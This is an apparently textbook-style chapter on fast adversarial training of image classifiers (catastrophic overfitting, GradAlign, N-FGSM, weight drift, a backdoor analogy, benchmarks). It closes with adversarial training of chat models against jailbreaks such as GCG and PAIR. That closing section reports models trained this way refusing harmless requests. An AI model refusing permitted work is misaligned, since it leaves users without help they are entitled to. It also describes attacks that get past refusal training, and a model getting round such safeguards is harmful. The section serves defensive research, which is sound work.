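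In *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training*, Li, Jana and colleagues (2020) compared two runs with a random start, one that seemed to succeed and one that collapsed around the 26th pass. They tested the networks every ten batches and found that the successful one had also suddenly lost its robustness, but regained it within a few batches. Testing once per pass would miss this. Li and colleagues suggest that the random start occasionally lets the attack find a useful direction again, which gives the network real adversarial examples to learn from. Recovery becomes less reliable in longer runs. They planned 25 runs of 100 passes, and every one collapsed before the 70th.

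They then removed the random start and instead switched to PGD training for a few batches whenever validation accuracy under PGD dropped suddenly. The network collapsed several times but recovered each time. A collapsed network therefore seems to be close to a robust one, since so little training restores it.

Li and colleagues' practical method keeps the random start, because it makes collapses rarer, and checks for a drop every 20 batches. On CIFAR-10 it reached 48.43% accuracy under a strong PGD attack after 28 minutes of training. The original fast method reached 46.14% in 12 minutes, and PGD training reached 51.74% in 166 minutes. Training with the repaired one-step method for 70 passes and then with PGD for at most ten more gave 53.09% in 41 minutes. They did not test these networks with AutoAttack.

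### GradAlign

If a loss of gradient alignment causes the collapse, then keeping alignment high should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's method, GradAlign, adds a penalty to the usual loss on FGSM examples:

L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ·[ 1 − cos( ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), ∇ₓL(θ, x + η, y) ) ]

Lowering the penalty requires computing how the pixel gradients change with the weights, which makes training about three times as slow as with plain FGSM. The table gives results on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 16/255, without early stopping.

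| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD-50 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, plain | 73.76% | 0.00% |
| One step, random start | 72.18% | 0.00% |
| Free, m = 8 | 48.10% | 0.00% |
| PGD, two steps | 68.65% | 9.92% |
| One step with GradAlign | 58.46% | 28.88% |
| PGD, two steps, with GradAlign | 61.38% | 29.80% |
| PGD, ten steps | 60.28% | 33.24% |

GradAlign prevented the collapse at this budget, while every low-compute method without it failed in at least some runs. Training with two attack steps did not reliably prevent the collapse either, and its results varied by 14 percentage points between runs. The robust accuracy of one-step training with GradAlign fell to 20.56% under AutoAttack.

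At the usual budget of 8/255, GradAlign has little practical advantage. It reached 47.58% accuracy under PGD, slightly less than the 48.43% of two-step PGD training, which needs about half as much computation. The results are more useful as evidence about the cause of catastrophic overfitting. Penalising the size of the gradient instead of changes in its direction gave only 13.64% accuracy at 16/255, with wide variation between runs, so the direction seems to matter.

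GradAlign also depends on its settings. *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022) found that on a longer training schedule, the default λ of 0.2 for CIFAR-10 did not prevent a collapse at 8/255 and had to be raised to 0.632.

### More noise and no clipping

De Jorge and colleagues propose a cheaper method, N-FGSM. For each batch, it does the following:

1. It adds noise to every pixel, drawn uniformly between −2ε and 2ε.
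2. It computes the gradient at the noisy image and takes one FGSM step of size ε from there.
3. It trains the network on the result without clipping it back to the budget.

With a budget of eight levels, a pixel in a training image can end up 24 levels from its original value, although the budget for testing stays at eight. De Jorge and colleagues treat the noise as data augmentation and the FGSM step as an attack on the augmented image.

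Clipping would interfere with the attack. Suppose the noise raises a pixel by 12 levels and the gradient points upwards. Clipping then sets the pixel to +8 whether or not the attack moves it, so the attack has no effect. Without clipping, the attack always moves the pixel by the full eight levels. In the experiments at 8/255, clipping lowered robust accuracy, and lowered it further as the noise increased.

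The table gives clean accuracy and then accuracy under AutoAttack for a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Budget | Plain FGSM | GradAlign | N-FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 88.59% / 65.99% | 88.55% / 65.65% | 88.36% / 66.06% |
| 6/255 | 85.17% / 54.00% | 85.23% / 53.99% | 84.56% / 53.94% |
| 8/255 | 86.62% / 0.00% | 81.69% / 44.11% | 80.36% / 44.36% |
| 12/255 | 78.51% / 0.00% | 73.46% / 28.66% | 71.03% / 30.45% |
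| 16/255 | 75.88% / 0.00% | 61.66% / 18.40% | 62.86% / 19.00% |

N-FGSM is about as robust as GradAlign for perturbations up to 8/255 and uses a third of the compute. Its clearest gain in robustness over GradAlign is at 12/255, where its clean accuracy is 2.4 points lower. Ten-step PGD training is more robust than N-FGSM, by a margin that grows with the perturbation size. In a few cases, the default amount of noise failed to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and de Jorge and colleagues had to double it for a wide residual network at 16/255.

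These results contradict the idea that training succeeds by keeping perturbations short. If the noise and the direction of the step are unrelated, a typical pixel moves about 1.5 times as far as in plain FGSM (√(4/3 + 1) times the budget), yet the network doesn't collapse. Longer perturbations are not enough by themselves, because plain FGSM with a larger step still failed. The noise has to be large relative to the step. With noise only between −ε and ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% accuracy under PGD at 8/255, and a step of 1.5ε gave zero.

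Niu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation*, arrived at nearly the same method by simplifying GradAlign. They first aligned the network's outputs for clean and noisy images instead of its gradients, which took about half the time. Training still succeeded when they dropped the alignment and kept only the noise. To test whether other kinds of variety would also work, they tried three common ways of varying training images, such as hiding a patch or blending two pictures. All three gave no robustness at 16/255, while noise gave 21.24% accuracy under AutoAttack. Niu and colleagues conclude that noise works by making the network more nearly linear around each image. De Jorge and colleagues' plots of the loss support this, since N-FGSM left it about as smooth as GradAlign did. The evidence is therefore consistent with the linearity explanation but not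 with the one based on perturbation length.

Preventing catastrophic overfitting does not prevent robust overfitting. On a long schedule, a network trained with N-FGSM reached 48.48% accuracy under PGD, then declined to 36.56% by the end of training without a sudden drop.

Results on ImageNet show the risk of relying on single runs. At 6/255, Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with a random start collapsed to 0.1% while plain FGSM kept 20.6%. De Jorge and colleagues found the reverse, with 16.49% for the random start and 0.08% for plain FGSM.

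### Drift of the weights

A loss surface can become more curved around the images only if the weights change. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, followed those changes through the collapse. Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved two sets of weights every 100 batches: the raw weights w, which training updates directly, and their running average w̄. After each update,

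w̄ ← 0.9995·w̄ + 0.0005·w

so the average mainly reflects the last 2,000 or so updates.

Between two checkpoints, the raw network's accuracy under PGD-10 fell from 44% to 11%, while its clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine similarity between the training attack and a PGD attack fell from 0.82 to zero. The averaged network's accuracy under PGD-10 stayed at 44–46% throughout.

Pan then examined the straight path between the two sets of weights:

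w(t) = w̄ + t·(w − w̄), for t from 0 to 1

This experiment used 12 pairs of checkpoints, six from before the collapse and six from after it, with a fresh training attack at each point on the path. The training loss stayed within 7.5% of its usual level along every path. On the six paths from after the collapse, the network lost between 69% and 77% of its robustness, mostly in roughly the last third of the path.

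Gradient descent corrects a change in the weights only if the change raises the loss. Pan argues that because the loss is nearly flat along these paths, training does not bring the weights back, and random noise in the updates makes them drift away from the robust region.

The 7.5% figure may understate how much the loss changes. The training protocol spreads 40% of each label's probability over all the classes, so with ten classes even a perfect fit has a loss of about 1.4, while random guessing has a loss of 2.3. If Pan's measurement includes this smoothing, a 7.5% change is roughly 0.15, or about a sixth of that range. This is still much smaller than the drop in robustness.

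Pan also argues informally that averaging cancels the drift, but the argument makes two incompatible assumptions: that the displacement is stationary, so averaging shrinks it, and that it grows over time like a random walk. The average of a whole random walk still has about a third of the variance of its end point. A running average should therefore lag behind the drift, and may eventually follow it. Records from other training runs fit this. Among runs whose raw weights had collapsed, the averaged weights also collapsed in 4 of 11 on CIFAR-10, 6 to 24 passes later, and in all 9 that Pan could check on CIFAR-100.

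More frequent measurements showed that the cosine between the two attack directions fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, which provides a short warning. Three-step PGD would have been too weak to detect the collapse, because accuracy under it rose to 86% as accuracy under ten-step PGD fell.

### Resetting the weights to their average

If the averaged weights stay robust for longer, an algorithm can use them to repair the network. After each pass, Pan's algorithm measures the raw weights' accuracy against PGD-10 on 1,000 validation images. If accuracy is more than eight points below its best so far, the algorithm replaces the raw weights with the average. It makes at most five resets, at least three passes apart. Pan chose eight points because accuracy never dropped by more than 6.5 points in healthy runs, but dropped by at least 9.6 in the first bad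 pass of every observed collapse.

The reset is part of a larger method whose training loss also penalises differences between the network's outputs for clean and attacked images, which helps to keep the average robust. The table compares the method's accuracy under AutoAttack with that of PGD training with weight averaging, which takes about twice as long.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
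|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |
| Pan's one-step method | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |

These results are strong for one-step training, but they are mostly due to the training loss. No run on CIFAR-100 or Tiny-ImageNet needed a reset, and only one of four did on CIFAR-10. Without the reset, two of four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed to about 7.5%, while the other two averaged 50.67%. Pan also acknowledges that four successes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate as high as 53%.

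Repeats of the one rescued run with different reset rules are better evidence that returning to the average works if it happens early enough. With the eight-point threshold, the network finished at 50.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. With a ten-point threshold, the reset came one pass later, when the average had already deteriorated, and the network finished at 7.94%. A reset at a fixed time just before the collapse, with no test to trigger it, gave 49.99%.

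The remedy does not fix plain FGSM training, which reached only 38.34% accuracy under AutoAttack even with it. Pan attributes this to the weights drifting steadily in one direction and pulling their average along. With no limit on resets, the algorithm reset the weights 68 times in 100 passes, each time to an average that was getting worse.

It also can't help when the validation test doesn't detect a collapse. One network trained without the reset had 59.2% accuracy under PGD-10 on the validation images, but 25.6% under PGD-50 on the test images and about 7.5% under AutoAttack. Pan suggests that the network had memorised the validation distribution, but it is unclear how, because the validation images were not in the training data.

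### The comparison with a backdoor

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, argue that the network learns to use the attack itself as a clue to the label. In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, called a trigger, to some training images, and the network learns to give a chosen answer whenever the trigger appears. An FGSM perturbation may work similarly through label leaking, the effect that Kurakin's team described. If perturbations for cats share a pattern, the network can identify an attacked cat from the perturbation without becoming more resistant to other changes.

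Zhao and colleagues found that collapsed networks classified attacked training images at least as accurately as clean ones, as would be expected if the perturbations acted as helpful triggers. They then kept a running average of the FGSM perturbations for each class and added a term to the training loss to discourage perturbations that resembled their class average. At a budget of 16/255 on CIFAR-10, the added term raised the final AutoAttack accuracy of training with a random start from 0.00% to 14.76%.

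The experiment suggests that shared patterns play a part, but other measurements fit the theory less well. Before the collapse, the perturbations for different classes formed separate groups. Afterwards the groups overlapped almost completely, although triggers that identify the class should make them easier to separate. Zhao and colleagues reply that the trigger is only a small part of each perturbation. They also found that perturbations within a class were less alike in FGSM training than in PGD training, which doesn't normally collapse.

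Their account led to two remedies. One is a pass of ordinary training on clean images after a collapse, a technique for removing backdoors. It restored some robustness, but the collapse tended to return. The other is a penalty on outlying weights, since these were more common in collapsed networks. For a weight w in a layer whose average absolute weight is m, the penalty is approximately

exp( |w − m|/m − 10 )·|w − m|

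A weight of 2m has an exponential factor of about 0.0001, while one of 11m has a factor of 1, so the penalty barely restricts ordinary weights. With this penalty, all three runs with a random start stayed stable at 16/255 and averaged 15.70% accuracy under AutoAttack. Clipping the outlying weights was less reliable, and a standard penalty on large weights didn't prevent the collapse. GradAlign collapsed in all three runs at this budget, unlike in its original tests, which is further evidence that its success depends on the training setup.

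### SORA and the size of the step

*SORA* traces the failure to a fixed step size. In its tests, a collapsed network trained with steps of 8/255 had high accuracy against FGSM steps of 6/255 but much lower accuracy against steps of 2/255, even though the smaller steps change the image less. The paper calls this epsilon overfitting, meaning that the network has learned to classify images correctly at the training step size but not reliably at smaller ones.

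An attack with the right step size would stop where the loss is highest. Let g be the gradient at the start, p its sign, and g′ the gradient after a trial step of size α₀ in the direction p. If the loss along this direction is a quadratic curve, its peak is at

α* = α₀ / (1 − s), where s = (p·g′)/‖g‖₁

The ratio s is the slope after the trial step divided by the slope before it. In the earlier example, FGSM with a step of 0.1 overshot the peak of the one-pixel loss 6δ − 100δ². The slope of this loss is 6 at the start and 2 after a trial step of 0.02, so s is 1/3 and α* is 0.03, exactly at the peak. If the loss is linear, s is 1 and there is no peak, so the algorithm uses its maximum step of 2ε.

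SORA needs no extra gradient computations because it reuses the gradient at the attacked image from the backward pass for the weight update, as free adversarial training does. It keeps a running average of s, uses it to set α* for the next batch, and then draws each pixel's step at random between 0 and α*. This only approximates the formula, because the actual steps vary while α₀ stays fixed at 0.02.

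The cosine similarity between the same two gradients, called PertAlign, falls as the loss becomes more curved, which gives an early warning of catastrophic overfitting. In one FGSM run, it began to fall about 50 batches before the accuracies under FGSM and PGD visibly diverged. GradAlign's measure fell at the same time but takes more computation.

On CIFAR-10, the algorithm used its maximum step almost throughout, so the adaptation had little effect. It mattered more on PathMNIST, a set of medical images on which other fast methods often collapse. The table gives clean accuracy, followed by accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255.

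| Training | PathMNIST | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 36.54% / 0.42% | 15.98% / 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% / 1.90% | 49.38% / 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% / 35.54% | 57.26% / 18.56% |

SORA used the same settings on every dataset, which is an advantage because searching for new settings can take more time than a fast method saves. The paper credits both the adaptive step and the random variation between pixels, but its tests on PathMNIST mainly support the adaptive step. Removing the adaptive step lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random variation lowered it only to 45.35%.

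### Which explanations fit together

The explanations based on linearity, drift and step size partly describe the same event. Gradient alignment, PertAlign and the agreement between one-step and multi-step attacks all fall when the network collapses. The loss can stay nearly constant as the weights change and still become sharply curved around the images, because one-step training measures it at only one altered version of each image. Drift could therefore be how a network reaches a state in which FGSM overshoots.

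A fixed step size can't be the cause by itself, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion's modified PGD training moved every pixel exactly to the limit and still produced robust networks. A fixed size seems harmful only when the attack can't find a good direction.

The main disagreement is over whether collapse lowers the training loss. In Pan's account, the weights drift into collapse without any such benefit. In the backdoor account, the network lowers its loss by using information in the perturbation, much as in the degenerate minimum that Tramèr's group described in 2017. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's four-filter network supports the backdoor account, since its loss under FGSM fell as it collapsed. Pan found no such drop at the end of the paths, but those measurements cover only a short period around the collapse. The weights might drift first, with the loss falling only once the network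 can use the perturbation.

Plain FGSM training looks more like a response to a reward than a random walk. Pan's three runs all collapsed between the 19th and 21st passes, and a consistent incentive would produce a steady drift that pulls the average along. Pan's own method may be closer to a random walk, since only some of its runs collapsed.

The accounts also differ on which part of the network is damaged. Zhao and colleagues suspect that outlying weights form a separate pathway for the perturbation. Pan took a collapsed network and restored the parts that had changed most, which together held the top 20% of the change, to their earlier values. This raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 4.3% to only 13.3%, compared with 40.9% before the collapse. The result is evidence against a small, removable pathway, although Pan restored whole blocks of weights and did not test individual outliers.

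A more direct test would be to add a class's average perturbation to new images. If a collapsed network then predicted that class regardless of what the images showed, the perturbation would be acting as a trigger, which would not follow from drift or curvature alone. Zhao and colleagues leave extracting such triggers to future work.

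## Fast and slow methods compared under one protocol

The original fast method, which uses a single attack step, fell about five points short of PGD training when both used the same recipe. Papers on later one-step methods report much better results, but they differ in their networks, schedules and safeguards against overfitting. In April 2026 Pan and Yao released the FastAT Benchmark to compare the methods on equal terms. In its tests, the best one-step methods come within about half a percentage point of well-tuned PGD training in robust accuracy and take less than half the time.

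### The protocol and the fair reference

The benchmark runs 19 fast training methods and two versions of PGD training from a single codebase. Each method trains a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and a PreActResNet-18 on Tiny-ImageNet. All use the same schedule of 100 passes through the data, weight decay and label smoothing, with no extra images. Pan and Yao keep the checkpoint with the highest PGD-10 accuracy on held-out training images, test it with AutoAttack, and average three runs with different random seeds. They don't state the perturbation budget, but the scores are typical of 8/255.

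Whether fast methods outperform PGD training depends largely on which PGD baseline is used. On CIFAR-10, plain PGD training reached 44.33% accuracy under AutoAttack, and 15 of the 19 fast methods scored higher. PGD training with weight averaging reached 50.49%, which no fast method matched. Averaging added only about 1% to the training time.

The averaged version of PGD is the fair reference for the fast methods, because Pan and Yao say they applied weight averaging to every method. The plain PGD row must be an exception, so comparing the fast methods with it would give them an advantage unrelated to the attack. Its score is also about four points below the one Pang and colleagues had reached with the same type of network and no averaging.

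The original fast recipe, one step from a random start, averaged 43.09% with a standard deviation of 5.33 points. The benchmark keeps the best checkpoint, so a run that collapses can still score above zero. Plain FGSM training, which usually collapses at 8/255, scored 37.28%, probably from a checkpoint saved before the collapse.

### How the best one-step methods work

NuAT adds a penalty to the ordinary loss on clean images, as TRADES does, but computes it for a whole batch at once. The changes an attack causes in the network's outputs form a matrix, with a row for each image and a column for each class. The penalty is the nuclear norm of this matrix, which is the sum of its singular values.

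Suppose a batch has two images and two classes. If the attack changes the outputs by (0.3, 0) for both images, the nuclear norm is 0.42. If it changes them by (0.3, 0) for one image and (0, 0.3) for the other, the nuclear norm is 0.6, although each change is the same size as before. NuAT therefore penalises varied changes more heavily than uniform ones. The one-step attack is designed to increase the same penalty.

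FGSM-PGI improves the starting point of the attack. Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training*, noticed that PGD with two steps is the same as FGSM from a start that the first step has already made adversarial. In their CIFAR-10 runs, FGSM training collapsed around the 20th pass and training with a random start around the 74th, while two-step training lasted all 110 passes. They get a similar start without the extra gradient by reusing old perturbations:

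1. The algorithm starts from a perturbation η saved earlier in training, for instance the one the same image had in the previous pass.
2. It takes one FGSM step from there and clips the result to the budget, giving δ.
3. It updates the weights to lower L(θ, x + δ, y) + λ‖f(x + δ) − f(x + η)‖², with λ = 10.

The second term penalises the network for responding differently to the old and new perturbations. Jia's group tested the starting point and the penalty separately. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at the best checkpoint.

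| Starting perturbation | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 37.07% | 46.80% |
| From the previous batch | 43.30% | 47.47% |
| From the same image in the previous pass | 43.39% | 47.94% |
| From the same image, with momentum over all passes | 43.99% | 49.00% |

Reusing perturbations prevented a collapse even without the penalty, but adding the penalty increased robustness further. With the penalty, a random start also remained stable and came within 2.2 points of the best version. The penalty raised training time from 51 to 73 minutes, while PGD training took 265 minutes.

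The advantage of momentum is doubtful. In the published formulas, each pass adds the new gradient sign, +1 or −1, to 0.3 times the running total. The total can't exceed 1/(1 − 0.3), or about 1.43, in magnitude, so the previous total contributes at most 0.43 and can't outweigh the new sign. Only the sign of the total affects the next start, so the last two rows should describe the same method, except at pixels whose gradient is exactly zero. Either the code differs from the formulas or the one-point difference is due to chance.

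LIET is based on the idea that one-step perturbations reveal the label, which also underlies the comparison with a backdoor. If that is right, a pattern computed on one input should affect a collapsed network's predictions on others. Pan, Yao and two colleagues report in *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination* (2025) that, after a collapse, patterns from certain inputs did make other images more likely to be classified as the intended class. The effect was strong at a perturbation budget of 16/255 but barely detectable at 8/255, so it may not explain collapses at 8/255.

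To remove this information, LIET computes an FGSM perturbation for each class on a uniform grey image. Before attacking a picture of a cat, it randomly adds or subtracts the "cat" pattern, so the pattern is no longer a reliable clue to the label. It then takes an ordinary FGSM step. LIET also smooths the labels and penalises differences between predictions for clean and attacked images.

All three methods combine a one-step attack with a penalty on changes in the network's output. Given the results from Jia's group, that penalty may account for more of the methods' success than the features unique to each.

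### Results

The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under AutoAttack. GAT, a predecessor of NuAT, penalises the Euclidean distance between outputs. SSAT tries several lengths for the FGSM step.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Seconds on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with weight averaging | 82.36% / 50.49% | 57.62% / 26.90% | 48.07% / 19.77% | 7,027 |
| One step, random start | 77.66% / 43.09% | 49.00% / 21.42% | 43.91% / 16.33% | 1,902 |
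| N-FGSM | 78.59% / 47.77% | 53.22% / 24.86% | 47.50% / 18.79% | 1,941 |
| NuAT | 80.98% / 50.10% | 52.63% / 14.41% | 26.63% / 10.20% | 2,937 |
| FGSM-PGI | 79.72% / 49.89% | 56.61% / 26.29% | 47.89% / 19.55% | 2,647 |
| LIET | 80.68% / 49.99% | 50.47% / 26.64% | 44.80% / 19.88% | 2,605 |
| GAT | 85.10% / 49.15% | 65.52% / 22.06% | 57.33% / 11.33% | 2,876 |
| SSAT | 84.80% / 38.33% | 66.79% / 18.83% | 59.82% / 11.94% | 2,121 |

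On CIFAR-10, NuAT, FGSM-PGI and LIET are 0.4 to 0.6 points less robust than PGD training with averaging, but they train in 37% to 42% of the time. LIET is 0.26 points less robust than PGD training with averaging on CIFAR-100 and 0.11 points more robust on Tiny-ImageNet, where the difference is within the variation between runs.

The fast methods differ more in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best three are 1.4 to 2.6 points behind PGD training. LIET is 7.2 points behind on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 behind on Tiny-ImageNet. FGSM-PGI is more balanced on those two datasets, at most one point behind in either clean or robust accuracy. However, it stores perturbations for every training image, so on Tiny-ImageNet it needs 18.6 GB of graphics memory, compared with 4.6 GB for LIET or PGD training.

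A faster option is FGSM-RS-CS, a version of the random-start method designed to converge more smoothly. It reached 48.64% on CIFAR-10 and 26.20% on CIFAR-100 in about 27% of PGD's training time.

NuAT failed on both harder datasets. On CIFAR-100 its robust accuracy fell to 14.41%, and its clean accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.39 points. Jia and colleagues found the same pattern four years earlier, with 49.09% on CIFAR-10 but 11.32% on CIFAR-100 and 10.28% on Tiny-ImageNet.

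The table also shows a trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, SSAT and GAT have the highest clean accuracy, about eight or nine points above PGD training, but are five to eight points less robust than it. Pan and Yao describe this as a consistent pattern, but GAT is an exception on CIFAR-10, where it gains 2.7 points of clean accuracy over PGD training and loses 1.3 points of robustness, a reasonable exchange for some users.

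A low robust score does not always result from a trade-off with clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, SSAT had 51.46% accuracy under PGD-50, 13 points more than under AutoAttack. The gap for PGD training with averaging was under four points, so SSAT's gradients are probably masked. The benchmark selects checkpoints by PGD accuracy, so it can choose a network that only looks robust. This may also have happened to ELLE, which penalises nonlinearity in the loss. ELLE's AutoAttack scores averaged 32.46% with a standard deviation of 25.27 points, which is about what two runs near 47% and a third near 3% would give.

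For small networks and images at this budget, fast training can replace slow training with little loss if the user chooses the method carefully. The original recipe is not good enough, and a high score on CIFAR-10 does not guarantee success on a dataset with more classes.

### The choice of settings

Pan and Yao helped to design LIET and FGSM-UAP, whose variants account for three more of the 19 fast methods. The benchmark's schedule, averaging rate and validation sets match those they had used to develop LIET, while other teams tuned their methods under different conditions. LIET may therefore have had an advantage, though the results don't look rigged, since NuAT beats LIET on CIFAR-10 and the code is public.

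NuAT's scores can vary widely with the settings. In the LIET team's earlier tests, it reached 19.55% on Tiny-ImageNet, almost twice its benchmark score. In the experiments for *SORA*, it reached 22.13% on CIFAR-100 with a PreActResNet-18, close to the 22.88% of ten-step PGD training. But it averaged only 18.60% on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and 7.13% with a larger WideResNet, so its failures don't depend only on the number of classes.

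### Larger perturbations

Most of the leading methods stop working when the attacker can change the image more. In the LIET paper's tests on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 16/255, NuAT had 0.13% robust accuracy and FGSM-PGI had 0.11%. LIET reached 25.22%, about the same as the 25.09% of PGD training with averaging, but its clean accuracy was 52.72%, compared with 71.10% for PGD training. On CIFAR-100 at the same budget, LIET was 0.6 points less robust than PGD training and almost 11 points less accurate on clean images.

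De Jorge and colleagues also found that NuAT and GAT collapse at larger budgets with their default attacks. Both remained stable when N-FGSM supplied the training examples, so the weakness seems to come more from the attack than from the penalty. *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) likewise describes a loss of clean accuracy that worsens as the budget grows.

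One-step training can also be harder under an ℓ0 budget, which limits how many pixels an attacker may change but not how much each one changes. Zhong and colleagues (2025) report in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training Against l0 Bounded Perturbations* that the loss is more uneven under such attacks, which makes catastrophic overfitting worse. Their method uses softened labels and a TRADES-like loss to narrow the gap between one-step and multi-step training.

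### Other images and networks

*SORA* provides an outside check, though its experiments didn't include FGSM-PGI or LIET. The largest gap between slow and fast methods was on the medical images of PathMNIST. With a PreActResNet-18, ten-step PGD training reached 50.70% accuracy under AutoAttack and two-step training 40.84%, while the best fast method, SORA itself, reached 35.54%. SORA's clean accuracy was 7.3 points higher than that of ten-step training, which partly makes up for its lower robustness. On TissueMNIST, which contains greyscale images of kidney cells, N-FGSM came within half a point of ten-step training, but the perturbation budget was only 3/255.

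The same study trained small vision transformers. On CIFAR-10, the original random-start method and two-step PGD training both reached 22.21% robust accuracy, and even plain FGSM didn't collapse. This is weak evidence that fast training suits transformers, because these networks did poorly in general. Their clean accuracy after adversarial training exceeded 46% in only one case, and the study gives no ten-step result for them. On PathMNIST, two-step training again did better, with 43.09% compared with 25.74% for SORA.

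Jia and colleagues trained ResNet-50s on full ImageNet for 90 epochs. Storing a perturbation for every image would have taken too much memory, so they used the version of FGSM-PGI that starts from the previous batch's perturbations. The table gives clean accuracy, then accuracy under PGD-50.

| Training | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, m = 4 | 68.37% / 48.28% | 63.42% / 33.08% | 52.09% / 12.92% | 127.7 |
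| One step, random start | 67.65% / 48.67% | 63.65% / 32.66% | 53.89% / 0.00% | 44.5 |
| FGSM-PGI, previous batch | 68.41% / 49.10% | 64.32% / 34.93% | 53.96% / 14.33% | 63.7 |

The methods hardly differ at 2/255, so a better starting point matters mainly at larger perturbation budgets. FGSM-PGI avoided the collapse at 8/255, but Jia's group didn't test these networks with AutoAttack or train one with PGD for comparison. The closest slow reference is the two-step ResNet-50 that Shafahi's team had trained at 4/255. It had almost the same clean accuracy as FGSM-PGI and was about 1.5 points more robust.

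## Adversarial training of language models

Developers usually train chat models to refuse harmful requests. A jailbreak is an input that gets past this training, and adversarial training can teach a model to refuse jailbreaks too. The attacker and the trainer have the same roles as in image classification, but the attacker changes words instead of pixels.

Adversarial training of an image classifier aims to keep the label correct when the picture changes. A language model only has to avoid harmful output, whatever the prompt, as Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*. A model could achieve this by refusing every request, so training must also preserve its usefulness.

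### Why training perturbs numbers instead of words

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how to change an embedding to make a harmful answer more likely, but the changed embedding usually doesn't match any token.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, whose embeddings are the single numbers 0, 1 and 3. A small gradient step might move the middle token from 1 to 1.2. Rounding to the nearest token gives 1 again, so the step has no effect. Reaching 3 takes a step of 2, and the gradient at 1 may not accurately predict how the loss changes over that distance. Attacks on text therefore search through many possible inputs, which takes far more computation than PGD.

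Directly perturbing the embeddings avoids the search, but distance between embeddings is a poor measure of difference in meaning. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) calls such perturbations "only very crude proxies" for real rewording. Only experiments can show whether training on these perturbations protects against attacks written in words.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

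R2D2, which Mazeika and others introduced in 2024, was the first adversarial training method to make language models more robust to a range of attacks. It trained on text found by GCG, an attack that searches for harmful combinations of tokens. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, replaced the search with ten gradient steps on the embeddings. Their main method, CAT, limits how far each token's embedding can move, in ℓ2 distance. The attack looks for a perturbation δ that makes a particular harmful answer more likely. The weight update then lowers

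−log p(safe | x + δ) + log p(harmful | x + δ) − log p(useful | u)

where x is a harmful request and u a harmless one. The first term rewards the model for a short, fixed refusal. The second penalises the harmful answer, and the third rewards a good answer to the harmless request. Xhonneux's team gave the third term twice the weight of each of the others and used seven harmless examples for every harmful one.

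The second term can dominate because it has no lower limit. Suppose the attacked model gives the refusal a probability of 0.8 and the harmful answer 0.01. Making the refusal certain would lower the loss by only 0.22, while reducing the harmful answer's probability to 0.0001 would lower it by 4.6. In early experiments, models stopped answering harmless requests when training pushed this term too far. The team therefore set thresholds beyond which the safety terms had almost no further effect.

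Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless examples. It measures how strongly the model prefers the refusal to the harmful answer:

h = log[ p(safe | x + δ) / p(harmful | x + δ) ] − log[ p₀(safe | x) / p₀(harmful | x) ]

where p₀ is the original model, which sees the request without a perturbation. The loss is (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.25, it is lowest at h = 2, where the ratio of the two probabilities is about 7.4 times the original model's. A stronger preference raises the loss again, so the model has less incentive to become extreme.

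### How much computation this saves

R2D2 needed 2,570 forward and backward passes through the model to compute one adversarial example, compared with 20 for CAT and CAPO. A whole training run took about 166 million passes for R2D2, 553,000 for CAPO and 234,000 for CAT. The 299-fold reduction that Xhonneux and colleagues report is for CAPO, and their totals imply a reduction of about 708-fold for CAT.

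The saving in money is much smaller. *MixAT* (2025) estimates that training Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, costs $192 with R2D2 and $20 with CAT. The number of passes through the model is therefore a poor measure of cost, probably because graphics processors can evaluate many candidate texts at once.

### Early results

Xhonneux's team tested each model on 40 harmful behaviours, so each success adds 2.5 points to an attack's score. The table also shows scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and the share of 40 simple harmless requests that each model answered. In the PAIR attack, another language model rewrites the request.

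| Model | Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | GCG success | PAIR success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Original | 69.4% | 97.5% | 25% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAT | 67.3% | 65% | 5% | 40% |
| Phi-3-mini | CAPO | 67.2% | 90% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | Original | 54.3% | 100% | 87.5% | 90% |
| Mistral-7B | CAT | 50.7% | 100% | 17.5% | 77.5% |
| Zephyr-7B | R2D2 | 61.7% | 42.5% | 0% | 60% |

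Training on embeddings substantially protected the models against GCG, although they had not trained on text attacks. Protection against PAIR was inconsistent. CAPO stopped PAIR completely on Phi-3-mini, while CAT had no effect on that model and little effect on Mistral.

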